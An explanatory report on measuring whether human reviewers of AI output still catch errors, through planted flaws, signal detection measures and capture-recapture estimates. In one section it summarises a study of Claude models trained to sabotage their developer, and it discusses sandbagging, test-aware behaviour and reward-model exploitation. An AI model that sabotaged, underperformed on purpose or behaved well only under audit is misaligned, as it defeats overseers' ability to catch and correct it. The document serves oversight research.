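# How to Tell When Human Oversight Has Stopped Catching AI Errors: Operational Tests and Tripwires

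## What does it mean for human oversight to stop catching errors?

Human oversight of an AI system is the work people do to notice when the system goes wrong and correct it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, agreed criteria or the law requires it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems to address the risks that remain despite technical safeguards.

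Adding a human reviewer to a process and documenting it is easier than establishing that the reviewer makes a difference. EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, counts oversight as effective only if human involvement makes outcomes tangibly better, and Gaube and colleagues likewise judge it by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. For a reviewer who approves or rejects AI output, this means the verdict has to depend on whether the output is right. Oversight has stopped catching errors when reviewers approve wrong outputs about as often as right ones, and it is weakening when the gap between those approval rates shrinks.

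### What reviewers do and what depends on it

A good deal of checking happens while a model is still in training. Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word in a huge body of text, then fine-tune it on good answers that people have written. After that comes reinforcement learning from human feedback. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual procedure. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developer fits a second model, the reward model, to these choices, and then adjusts the language model so that it produces answers which the reward model scores highly. The fit normally assumes that each answer has a hidden quality r, and that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference:

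P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

This formula has no term for whether an answer is correct. Suppose answer B contains a mistake that most raters miss but reads better than answer A, so 70% of raters choose it. The fitted reward for B then exceeds that for A by ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like B. Liu and colleagues warn that a model trained hard against an imperfect reward model may exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of improving. Developers add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, which limits the damage but does not correct the wrong labels. Unnoticed errors are therefore especially harmful here, because training on human approval can raise approval without raising correctness.

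The raters may be careful and qualified. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, drew reviewers from the contractor pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and look things up, and took a median of about fifty minutes to critique one answer.

Code review is the second large use of human verdicts. A programmer reads a proposed change to software and decides whether to accept it. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's model, Claude, writes more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, and that the company's engineers ship roughly eight times as much code as before. Some people already regard human review as a bottleneck, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*, and Anthropic now runs an automated Claude reviewer over every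 proposed change. If a human reviewer approves a faulty change, the fault goes into the product or into the tools the company uses to build its next model.

Reviewers also read audit transcripts, which record the messages in an AI agent's run, the commands it issued and their results. Auditors check whether the agent broke a rule or did something nobody asked for, and a developer may rely partly on their findings when deciding whether to release a model. Most of any transcript is routine, so the auditor is searching for a rare line in a long text, which is a different job from judging a finished answer.

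Verdicts on single outputs often also inform decisions about the whole system. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which developers look at many cases and decide whether to retrain or redesign the system. If the developers' figures come from the reviewers' verdicts, both kinds of oversight miss any error that a reviewer approves.

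### Three causes of failure

A reviewer may approve a wrong output because she cannot see the error, because she is no longer looking, or because something has persuaded her that the output is correct. These causes roughly correspond to failures of the preconditions that Gaube and colleagues set for successful monitoring: the relevant cues have to be available, and the overseer has to notice them and interpret them correctly. Each cause needs a different remedy. A reviewer who lacks the knowledge to spot an error gains little from more time per item, while training in the subject does little for someone who approves outputs without checking them.

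Human reviewers miss some errors because they cannot see them. McAleese and colleagues had contractors plant bugs in code and found that AI critics, models that write criticisms of an answer, caught many more of them than human reviewers did. After reading the human reviews, the researchers attributed most of the difference to the reviews' brevity, missing domain knowledge (of particular Python libraries, for example) and the difficulty of some bugs, in that order. Only the last two are reasons a reviewer would be unable to see a bug. Since brevity ranked first, a missed bug was not necessarily beyond the reviewer's ability to find.

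The same team ran a critic over ChatGPT training answers that a rater had marked "flawless". Where the critic reported a problem, people who reviewed the answer with the critique in hand agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the rating. In a separate replication without critiques, a second rater lowered the rating of "flawless" answers that much only 6% of the time. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged. Still, the difference suggests that adding another unaided rater would catch few of these errors.

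Reviewers can also lose the ability to catch errors. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, argues that people stay competent to judge work by doing it, and that AI systems now do that work for them. Its example is a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and writes none. The article doesn't measure this effect, but if it is right, a better model weakens reviewers' ability to find errors while also making those errors harder to find.

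Oversight can also stop catching errors because reviewers are no longer looking. Claude Code is a programming agent which, in its manual mode, asks the user to approve commands before it runs them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers in which experimenters replaced one ordinary prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of such commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. This decline within a single session is probably due to fading attention rather than lack of knowledge. Anthropic published the figures to justify a feature that replaces manual approval, and the testers worked in a test environment where their own projects were not at risk. People guarding their own files may do better, but they would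 have to do much better for the refusal rate to be reassuring.

Organisations can unintentionally cause oversight to stop catching errors. Gaube and colleagues point out that people are poor at long stretches of passive monitoring, and that productivity targets may reward accepting AI output quickly over reviewing it critically. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants did an annotation task with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting them took a little extra effort.

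Participants with more favourable attitudes towards AI also corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions, and persuasion may be part of the explanation. A persuaded reviewer looks at the output and may well know enough to catch the error, but accepts the output because it, or the material around it, is convincing. This is related to automation bias, the wider tendency to over-rely on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that when an AI agent writes a detailed, authoritative-looking description of a code change, programmers are prone to accept the description without checking it, and that later stages of the review then build on the mistake. The paper presents this as a foreseeable weakness of its own proposed system and did not measure how often it happens. Training that rewards whatever raters approve of could produce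 this kind of persuasion without any intention to deceive.

### Skill and readiness to flag

A reviewer can make two kinds of mistake, and measuring performance requires counting both. An escaped error is a flawed output that the reviewer approved, and a false alarm is a sound output that the reviewer flagged as flawed. The detection rate is the share of flawed outputs that reviewers flag, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that they flag. The detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, since a reviewer who flags everything detects every flaw.

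Signal detection theory, which psychologists and engineers developed for problems such as spotting a faint blip on a noisy screen, combines the two rates. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people overseeing AI. Picture each output as giving the reviewer some impression of wrongness. Flawed outputs give a stronger impression on average, but the two bell curves overlap, and the reviewer flags whatever exceeds her threshold. Sensitivity is how well she tells flawed from sound work, separate from how readily she raises a flag. Its usual measure, d' (read "d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations:

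d' = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is about 1.28 and z(20%) is about −0.84. The criterion c measures where the reviewer's threshold sits. It equals −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false alarm rate)], and a lower value means the reviewer flags outputs more readily. The table compares two reviewers who see the same 1,000 outputs, 50 of which are wrong.

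| | Quick to flag | Slow to flag |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 90% | 70% |
| False alarm rate | 20% | 5% |
| d' | 2.12 | 2.17 |
| c | −0.22 | 0.56 |
| Errors found, of 50 | 45 | 35 |
| Escaped errors | 5 | 15 |
| Sound outputs flagged, of 950 | 190 | about 48 |

Measured by d', the two reviewers have nearly the same skill, and the slow flagger is if anything slightly better, yet she misses three times as many errors. Which reviewer an organisation should prefer depends on how much harm a missed error does compared with a wasted investigation. A manager who complains about false alarms can move a reviewer from the left column to the right without any loss of skill, and the remedy is to change the instructions. A fall in d' is more serious because no threshold then restores the old combination of rates. At d' = 0, the reviewer flags sound and flawed work equally often, so her verdicts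 give no information about correctness. The value can even be negative if wrong outputs look more convincing than right ones.

Anthropic's article on its experiment gives no false alarm rate for the human testers, so their d' is unknown. If they refused 13.6% of safe commands, the same share as of unsafe ones, their d' would be zero, meaning they did not distinguish safe commands from unsafe ones at all. If they refused 3% of safe commands, the rate at which ordinary users refuse permission prompts in the product, it would be about 0.8, which is still poor.

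Some evidence suggests that AI advice can shift people's decision threshold without changing their skill. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some worked alone, and others had various kinds of help from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity (d') differed significantly between the groups, but the criterion (c) did. People who received a recommendation accepted a theme on less evidence than people working alone, with c lower by 0.19 to 0.34 depending on the design. People who got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation stayed close to the unaided group. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity but were just as susceptible to the shift.

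Each person judged only 20 puzzles, so individual d' values are noisy. The participants were members of the public, so "expert" here means someone good at the puzzle. They also weren't looking for errors in AI output, so the size of the shift may not carry over to reviewers who are. Still, an employer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the shift.

### Why the failure is silent

An organisation monitoring its own review process normally sees how many outputs reviewers approved and how many errors they found, but not how many errors escaped, because nobody flagged those. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 outputs, and then another 1,000 after the developer has improved the model, with no false alarms in either batch.

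| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 50 | 20 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 30% |
| Errors found | 40 | 6 |
| Escaped errors | 10 | 14 |
| Outputs approved | 960 | 994 |

The figures the organisation can see all look better. Errors found have dropped from 40 to 6, and the approval rate has risen from 96% to 99.4%. But more errors get through than before, even though the model makes fewer than half as many. Approvals would still rise, from about 912 to 945, if reviewers also wrongly rejected a constant 5% of correct outputs.

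The trouble is that the number of errors found is a product:

errors found = outputs × error rate × detection rate

The organisation knows the first factor and the result, but not the other two factors. Finding six errors might mean a very good model and alert reviewers, or a fairly good model and inattentive ones. A manager who still believes in the old 80% detection rate would divide 6 by 0.8 and conclude that the model made seven or eight errors and that one or two escaped, when the model actually made 14.

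A decline in detection does not always outweigh an improvement in the model. In this example, the later period is worse only because detection fell below 50%, the point at which 10 of the 20 errors would escape. But detection may decline as the model improves, because a more capable model leaves fewer and subtler errors, and reviewers who rarely find anything have less reason to look hard.

Approval rates are especially uninformative when errors are rare. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and took this as a sign that many of them click through by reflex. That may well be right, especially since the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. But most commands are presumably safe, so an attentive user would approve nearly all of them too. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, the approval rates of users who catch every dangerous command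 and users who catch none would differ by only a tenth of a percentage point. The planted command was needed to distinguish between these users.

### Four ways to measure it

Each of the following tests brings in information that the ordinary review record lacks.

- Planting known flaws among the items under review gives the detection rate for those flaws and, if the testers also include items they know to be sound, the false alarm rate and d'.
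- Comparing assisted raters, who judge with the help of an AI system such as a critic, with unassisted raters, who judge without one, estimates how much accuracy the unassisted raters lose for want of that help.
- Timing verification estimates the time to verify, meaning the working time a reviewer needs to reach a verdict of a stated accuracy on one output.
- Scoring old verdicts against delayed ground truth, reliable evidence of correctness that arrives only after the verdict, estimates what share of the approved outputs were escaped errors.

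A developer could attach a tripwire to any of these measurements by setting a threshold in advance and committing to a stated action if it is crossed. Some of the tests would suit this much better than others. Planting flaws measures the detection rate most directly, because the testers know where the errors are.

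## How do planted flaws measure what reviewers catch?

A planted-flaw test puts known errors into the work that reviewers check and counts how many they find. If testers plant 40 flaws and reviewers find 26 and miss 14, the detection rate for those flaws is 65%. Testers can calculate this rate without knowing how often the model makes errors. Most of the work is in designing and running the test so that the rate accurately reflects how well reviewers catch the model's real errors.

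### The procedure

Testers start with a sample of the work that reviewers ordinarily see, with the usual range of lengths and subjects. For their study of AI critics, McAleese and colleagues took nearly all their items from the questions and answers that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, keeping answers that were at least half Python code. Reviewers should not have seen the correct version of the work before. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents*, a pilot trial with junior doctors, used articles from 2004 to 2007 because the participants were unlikely to have read them.

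Someone who knows the subject then edits an item to add a specific error, and writes down what the error is, where it is and why it matters. This has to be done before any reviewer sees the item, so that the testers can't decide afterwards that a vague complaint was close enough. OpenAI's contractors described each bug they planted as if they had caught it in a code review, and the researchers in the junior doctors' trial kept a list of all ten errors they had put into each manuscript.

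Planting a flaw can leave traces, such as a comment that no longer matches the code beneath it, and a reviewer who notices the trace gets credit for finding the flaw. McAleese and colleagues checked for such traces by training models to predict whether someone had tampered with the code. Small models struggled, which suggests that the edits left no obvious traces. Testers could also make harmless edits to the items without planted flaws, so that reviewers can't use signs of editing to tell which items are flawed.

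Testers then mix the flawed items with untouched ones, which they use to measure the false alarm rate. But an untouched item may contain a natural error, one the model made on its own. Suppose 10 of 200 untouched items contain natural errors, and a careful reviewer flags 8 of those along with 8 of the 190 sound items. Testers who assume that all 200 are sound will count 16 false alarms, a rate of 8%, when half of those flags are correct and the true rate is about 4%. Someone therefore has to vet the untouched items first, or at least check every flag on them afterwards.

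Reviewers must not know which items are flawed, and preferably not when a test is running. The people who score the reviews also need blinding. In OpenAI's study, the contractors who scored critiques did not know whether a person or a model had written them, and nobody scored their own critiques in the evaluation. Ruling out self-scoring was sensible because contractors who rated their own bug descriptions during training data collection typically gave them higher marks than independent raters did.

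Reviewers also have to say what is wrong. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, point out that most research on supervising AI has asked only whether judges reach the right verdict, and much less often whether judges who reject a flawed solution have identified its actual problem. A judge who rejects it for a bad reason may well fail on the next one. Some arithmetic shows how much this can distort a result. If a reviewer sees a share p of the planted flaws, and rejects a share f of everything else for unfounded reasons, then

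share of flawed items rejected = p + (1 − p) × f

A reviewer who sees 60% of the flaws and has an f of 10% rejects 64% of the flawed items. So does one who sees only 40% and has an f of 40%. Counting a rejection as a detection only if the reviewer names the planted flaw separates the two. (For d', which assumes the same yes-or-no verdict on both kinds of item, testers should still use the plain rejection rates.)

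What a test counts as a catch can greatly change the result. Hudes's *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* describes a 2026 preprint in which researchers gave 225 physicians written neurocritical-care cases with AI advice attached. Physicians made a harmful decision 49.4% of the time when the researchers had steered the advice towards a harmful choice, compared with 2.0% when the advice was sound. Only 2 of the 225 detected that someone had manipulated the advice. The physicians resisted about half of the bad advice, but almost all of them would fail a test that counted only whether they noticed the manipulation. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, so the exact figures deserve caution, but a test of reviewers could easily produce the same gap between decisions and detection.

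A test report should give the false alarm rate beside the detection rate, so that readers don't mistake a change in how readily reviewers flag problems for a change in the reviewers' skill.

Good planted flaws are expensive to make, and FindTheFlaws is an attempt to supply them ready-made. Recchia and colleagues published its five datasets in the proceedings of the 2026 AAAI conference. The datasets cover medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban, a constructed language. Each has questions with long worked solutions, and experts have either confirmed each solution as correct or marked its specific errors. The researchers obtained some of the flawed solutions by adversarial selection, which generally means keeping items that a model gets wrong. For others, they prompted a model to introduce a flaw, and experts then reviewed the result and sometimes rewrote it.

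Leading models varied a good deal in performance when the team tested them as critics, and human experts beat the best model on some of the datasets. Those results date from 2025 or earlier and probably understate what current models can do. The annotations are still useful for testing people, but anyone can download them, so reviewers or their AI assistants may have seen the answers. The errors also make the final conclusion wrong, so a reviewer who can check the conclusion another way doesn't need to find the faulty step. A developer would still have to plant flaws in its own code to learn how well its code reviewers are doing.

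### Planted bugs in code

OpenAI's 2024 study is old for this field and used GPT-4-family models, but few tests of the people who rate AI output are as well documented. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into answers ChatGPT had written. The researchers gave them access to an AI critic and asked them to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not strictly enforce this rule, but they found that it made the bugs noticeably harder to find, both for critics and for themselves.

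Other contractors from the same pool then reviewed the altered code, taking a median of about fifty minutes per critique. They could decline a task but did so only 4% of the time. AI critics reviewed the same code. Scorers read the description of the planted bug and rated each critique on a seven-point scale, from definitely missing the bug to definitely including it. The scorers agreed with one another more on this question than on whether a critique was comprehensive or contained trivial complaints, which is a good reason to document flaws in advance.

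CriticGPT, which the team had trained to criticize, outdid the contractors, and so did ordinary ChatGPT when prompted for criticism. This is more striking because contractors were supposed to keep bugs that a model tended to miss. CriticGPT had an advantage, since most of its training data came from the same bug-planting exercise and the human reviewers had no comparable practice. But the prompted ChatGPT had no such training and also beat them comfortably. McAleese and colleagues thought it was surely possible to find people who would outperform the models. Their claim was about experienced contractors of the kind OpenAI used, who are the relevant group for judging whether OpenAI's checking worked.

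The study is less informative about false alarms. Every item in the main evaluation contained a known bug, so reviewers had no sound code to flag by mistake, and d' can't be calculated from the results. The scorers recorded whether each critique included an invented or trivial problem, and critiques by models did so far more often than critiques by people. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the planted bug, but also more likely to include something spurious. A reviewer could therefore raise her score just by making more claims.

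The team used this trade-off in a search procedure that generated 28 candidate critiques for each answer and chose among them by a quality score plus an adjustable bonus for each passage criticised. Raising the bonus gave longer critiques that covered more real problems and more imaginary ones, much as lowering the threshold in signal detection theory gives more hits and more false alarms. To compare two reviewers fairly, testers would need to measure their catch rates at a similar level of false complaints. The contractors' short reviews were at the cautious end of this trade-off.

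The researchers also paired contractors with CriticGPT by giving them a review form that already contained its comments. The contractors often deleted comments or kept them unchanged, and less often added their own. These teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone, and invented fewer problems. On code with natural errors that a contractor had caught earlier, scorers preferred the teams' critiques to those of unaided people about 60% of the time, and preferred CriticGPT's own critiques to those of unaided people 63% of the time.

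The people in these teams seem to have contributed mainly by filtering out the critic's false complaints, which waste time and can mislead whoever acts on them. But if contractors rarely added complaints of their own, a bug the critic missed probably went unnoticed. An organisation that tested only the teams would get a high detection rate that depended largely on the critic, and would learn little about whether its people could still find errors without one.

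CriticGPT found hundreds of problems that nobody had planted in ChatGPT training answers rated "flawless". Most were in non-code tasks, although the team had trained the critic on code. These cases can't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many errors the "flawless" answers contained in total. They do show that contractors in the same pipeline were also approving natural errors, so the poor result on planted bugs was not merely due to those bugs being unusually hard to spot.

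A smaller experiment in the same study removed the problem of thresholds altogether. The researchers sampled many ChatGPT solutions to difficult programming problems and ran each solution against a set of tests. They then showed contractors pairs in which one solution had passed and the other had failed. The contractors had twenty minutes to choose the correct one and could not run the code. A reviewer gains nothing here by being quick to complain, because exactly one solution in each pair is wrong. Guessing gives 50%, and under the usual bell-curve assumptions the share of correct choices converts directly into sensitivity:

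d' = √2 × z(share correct)

A reviewer who is right 76% of the time thus has a d' of about 1. The team found that people's accuracy fell as the problems got harder, and that critiques from an early critic did not help them significantly. This design suits a developer that wants a clean measure of skill. It measures alertness less well, because a reviewer who knows that one of two solutions is broken has a strong reason to look for the fault. At work, she normally gets one solution that is probably fine.

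### Planted errors in medical papers

Medical journals tried planted flaws on a large scale well before current AI systems existed. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) reports a trial at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, that tested whether a workshop or a self-teaching package made reviewers better. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), the same group used the trial's data to count which errors its 607 reviewers had caught.

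The researchers took three published reports of randomised controlled trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance. They removed the authors' names and other identifying features, as *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes. They then added nine major and five minor errors to each report and sent the reports to reviewers. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of the peer review system, between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each one.

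On average they found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third (29% to 33%). The standard deviation on the first paper was 1.9, so even a reviewer one standard deviation above the average found about half. Haste doesn't look like the main explanation. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review, reports that trained reviewers spent a mean of about 117 minutes and untrained ones 109. Training had only a slight effect on how many errors people found.

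The error reviewers caught most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments, which undermines the purpose of a randomised trial. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection identified it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not. So many reviewers recommended rejection without noticing this flaw, and some noticed it but didn't recommend rejection. An editor who looked only at the recommendations couldn't have identified either group.

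These percentages are shares of errors, while a detection rate as defined earlier is a share of flawed items, and the two can differ widely. If a reviewer had an independent 29% chance of spotting each major error, she would find at least one of the nine about 95% of the time. The real figure was probably lower, because the number of errors caught varied more between reviewers than independent chances would produce (a standard deviation of 1.9 instead of about 1.4). Still, a reviewer who catches 29% of errors can be fairly reliable at detecting that a paper with nine of them is flawed, but she would probably miss the bug in a code change that contains only one, so the share of errors is the relevant number for that kind of review.

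In October 2026 a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California gave the same task to 15 large language models and described the results in a preprint, *Large language models detect methodological errors that human peer review misses in clinical trials*. Geekweek, a Polish technology site, reports that the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, found 96% of the planted errors, compared with 27% for the human reviewers in the original experiment. The human figure is slightly below the averages given above, perhaps because the new study counts errors differently. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol found 94%, and even the weakest model found more than half. None had special training in reviewing medical papers, and their average time per review ranged from 1.4 to 16.3 minutes.

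The models might have done well because they remembered the original articles, which had been available for many years. The team therefore planted errors in 58 trials published in 2026, most of them after the models' training had ended, and gave the models no internet access. Detection reached 99%, so memory is unlikely to explain the result. The junior doctors' trial took the opposite precaution, using old articles because they were the safe choice there.

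A more serious objection is that nobody had asked the original reviewers to list every error, and many may have stopped once they had found one bad enough to justify rejection. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, called the comparison somewhat unfair because a language model does not stop looking. The models could also draw on reporting standards that were not yet in general use in 2008. The comparison thus mixes a difference in ability with differences in instructions and in period. Researchers could easily separate them by giving present-day reviewers the same papers and telling half of them to list everything they find. Until someone does that, 27% is best read as the share of errors that reviewers reported under ordinary instructions. An editor who relies on ordinary reviews to get papers corrected still needs this number.

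The repeat included control papers without planted errors, and the models reported faults in 14% to 29% of them. If the best model's false alarm rate on the 2026 trials was in that range, and if that rate and the 99% detection rate are based on the same kind of verdict, its d' would be between about 2.9 and 3.4. But some of the flags may have been correct. The models objected to unaltered papers in leading journals, including *JAMA* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*, most often because the conclusions went further than the results supported, which is often a fair criticism. Experts would have to check each flag to determine how many were false alarms and how many were natural errors that the original reviewers had let through.

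Rust has said that he will no longer review papers without AI, and that relying on people alone is becoming dangerous and unethical. The results are a good reason to use a model as an extra reader, but they don't measure how well a person performs with a model, because they compare people and models working separately.

### Planted saboteurs

The planted flaw can also be a whole model. Before releasing a new model, Anthropic audits it to see whether it behaves in harmful ways that nobody asked for. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a lightweight version of that audit on five versions of an internal Claude model. They trained three of them to damage Anthropic's work when the company used them, for instance by breaking code or giving unhelpful answers. The other two had no such training and served as controls.

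An automated auditing agent tested all five models in about 700 scenarios and produced roughly 2,100 transcripts, with scores and a summary report for each model. A human auditor, who did not know which models were which, then had two hours to review this material. He identified all five correctly. He put the chance that each saboteur was trying to sabotage the company at over 97%, and the chance for each control at under 50%. The controls had given him some cause for suspicion. In one transcript, for example, a control acting as a monitor gave a clearly misleading report.

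Working alone, the automated agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts almost always described the other two models' sabotage correctly, but it lost this evidence when it combined thousands of transcripts into averages and a summary. If 20 of 2,100 transcripts score 10 for bad behaviour and the rest average 2, for example, the overall average is 2.08, hardly different from an innocent model's. The human auditor succeeded by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. An automated auditor might do the same if it were designed to report the worst cases instead of the mean. Treutlein and colleagues note that the agent would have caught all three saboteurs if it had compared them with the production model, which misbehaves less than their controls did.

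This is encouraging evidence that the human part of the audit is useful, but it comes from only five models, and someone labelling them by coin toss would get all five right one time in 32. The auditor was also a co-author who does the equivalent job in Anthropic's real audits, and he knew he was looking for saboteurs. An auditor may look less hard in a real audit, where the most likely finding is that nothing much is wrong.

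The main limitation, which the team states prominently, is that the saboteurs were overt. The researchers had not trained the models to hide their actions or evade an audit, and the intention to sabotage sometimes appeared explicitly in the models' output. A model that did slightly worse work than it could would be much harder to catch, because each lapse would look like an ordinary mistake and the auditor would have to compare average performance over many tasks. A model that recognised the audit as a test might behave well until it was over. The experiment therefore establishes a minimum standard, since an audit that failed to find these three models would have been of very little use.

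### Planting flaws during live work

All of these experiments were one-off exercises, but a developer worried about declining oversight needs a measurement that continues while people do their jobs. Airport security has had one, called threat image projection, for more than two decades. Software in the baggage X-ray machines occasionally adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag. The screener sees what looks like an ordinary bag with a weapon in it and has to decide within seconds whether to stop it.

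If the screener presses the alarm button, a message tells her that the threat was fictional, and the machine removes the image so that she can inspect the real bag. If she lets the bag go, a message tells her that she missed a projected threat. Either way, the system records her decision, the time she took and the type of threat. Over weeks or months, supervisors can work out detection rates for each screener and each type of threat, and see whether performance drops late in a shift. They can also work out false alarm rates from alarms on bags without a projected image, once a search has shown whether those bags held a real threat.

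The projected images also make screeners more alert. Real bombs are so rare that most screeners never see one, and it's hard to stay alert for something that never comes. Projected threats come up regularly and give screeners a reason to keep looking. The resulting detection rate is therefore for screeners who expect to be tested, and may overstate how well they would do if the testing stopped. For an organisation that intends to keep testing, the added alertness is mostly a benefit.

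A developer could copy much of this for code review. Software would occasionally place a change with a documented bug in the reviewer's queue, record her verdict and what she said was wrong, and tell her afterwards that it was a test. It must also keep the change out of the product even if she approves it. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands in Claude Code worked similarly, but only with testers in a test environment.

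Planting bugs in code would be harder in some ways than planting images of weapons in airport scans. A code reviewer may judge only a handful of substantial changes in a day, compared with the hundreds of bags a screener judges in a shift, so evidence about any one reviewer would build up slowly. An image of a knife fits into almost any suitcase, but a bug has to make sense in the code around it, and someone has to write it or check it. Reviewers also talk to one another, so a memorable bug is of little use a second time. If an AI reviewer reads each change first, the developer has to decide whether to leave its comments visible during the test. If they stay visible, the test measures the human and the AI reviewer together, and a human who has stopped reading the code may still score well.

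## Do planted flaws resemble the errors a model really makes?

A reviewer who finds 90% of planted flaws may still miss most of the model's real errors if those are more subtle or of a different kind, and her score would not show it. This is the strongest objection to planted-flaw tests, and it applies even when the blinding and scoring are perfect. The people who write the flaws often know what the review guidelines cover, so an error that nobody has thought of is likely to be missing from both the guidelines and the test.

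The objection matters less when reviewers score low, because people who miss crude planted bugs are unlikely to do better on subtle natural ones. A low score is misleading mainly when the planted flaws are harder to find than natural errors. This can happen if testers keep only the flaws that an AI critic tends to miss, as OpenAI asked its contractors to do.

### Estimating how many errors remain

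Software engineers have used planted errors to estimate how many errors are left in a program. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a technical report for the US Air Force, credits the idea to H. D. Mills and traces the method to wildlife surveys. To estimate how many fish live in a lake, a biologist catches some, tags them and puts them back. The share of tagged fish in the next catch indicates the size of the whole population.

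Suppose testers plant S flaws in a body of work that also contains an unknown number N of natural errors. Reviewers find s of the planted flaws and n natural errors. If both sorts are equally easy to find, the reviewers should have found about the same share of each:

n / N ≈ s / S, and therefore N ≈ n × S / s

If reviewers find 15 of 20 planted flaws, their detection rate is 75%. If they also find 30 natural errors, the work contained about 30 × 20 / 15 = 40 natural errors, and they missed about 10.

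The estimate's weak point is its assumption that natural errors are as easy to find as planted ones. Let k be the detection rate for natural errors divided by the rate for planted flaws. The estimate then becomes n × S / (k × s). In the table, reviewers always find 30 natural errors and 15 of the 20 planted flaws, and only k changes.

| k | Detection rate for natural errors | Natural errors in total | Escaped errors |
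|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 40 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 56% | 53 | 23 |
| 0.5 | 37.5% | 80 | 50 |
| 0.25 | 19% | 160 | 130 |

If natural errors are half as easy to find, 50 remain instead of 10, but the testers see the same results. Chance matters much less. Reviewers with a true detection rate of 75% could easily find 13 or 17 of the 20 planted flaws, which would change the estimated total number of errors from 40 to 46 or 35. Testers can reduce that uncertainty by planting more flaws, but more flaws of the same kind don't help them estimate k.

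*Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* acknowledges a general impression that any programmer would quickly find some errors while other errors consistently went unfound, though hard data were scarce at the time. An estimate that assumes all errors are equally hard to find therefore tends to count only the easier ones.

The same report describes a variant that needs no planted flaws. Two people check the same work independently, and the errors the first person finds take the place of the planted ones. If the first finds 20 errors, the second finds 25, and 6 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 25 / 6, or about 83. All of these errors are natural, so there is no need to check whether they are realistic.

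The estimate can still be too low when some errors are harder to find than others. Imagine 60 easy errors and 40 that neither reviewer can see. If each reviewer independently finds half of the easy ones, they will have about 30 each and 15 in common, and the estimate will be 60, which leaves out the 40 hard errors. If the reviewers look for different things, their lists overlap too little and the estimate comes out too high. This could easily happen if an organisation compared a person's list with an AI critic's.

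### Flaws in the text and flaws of omission

One way to relax the assumption is to sort errors by kind and make a separate estimate for each. Two of the three models in the 1977 report do something like this with categories of difficulty. Sorting is worthwhile only if detection varies by kind, and some recent evidence from an AI assessor suggests that it can vary a lot.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations*, built a system around OpenAI's older GPT-4o model to check a common type of policy study. These studies compare how outcomes changed in places that adopted a policy with how they changed elsewhere, and the comparison is sound only under certain assumptions. The system looks for the evidence a study offers for each assumption and rates the risk that the evidence is inadequate.

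The team wrote a short fictional study with supporting evidence on eleven points, then made 33 flawed versions with one flaw each. In 22 versions, they rewrote a passage to describe a faulty design choice (a flaw of commission). In the other 11, they deleted the section that supplied the evidence (a flaw of omission). The system caught between 86% and 91% of the commission flaws, depending on the run, but only 45% of the omissions.

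The system's design explains much of this gap. It first searched the text for relevant passages and declined to give a rating if it found none, which is what happened with all six omissions it missed. When the researchers skipped the search and showed the assessor where the evidence should have been, it flagged all eleven. The finding is therefore weak evidence about whether a language model can recognise an omission once someone points to it. It does suggest that a reviewer who works through what is on the page may never ask what is missing. That seems plausible for people too, since a missing security check gives a programmer no suspicious line to stop at, but the study did not test human reviewers on planted flaws.

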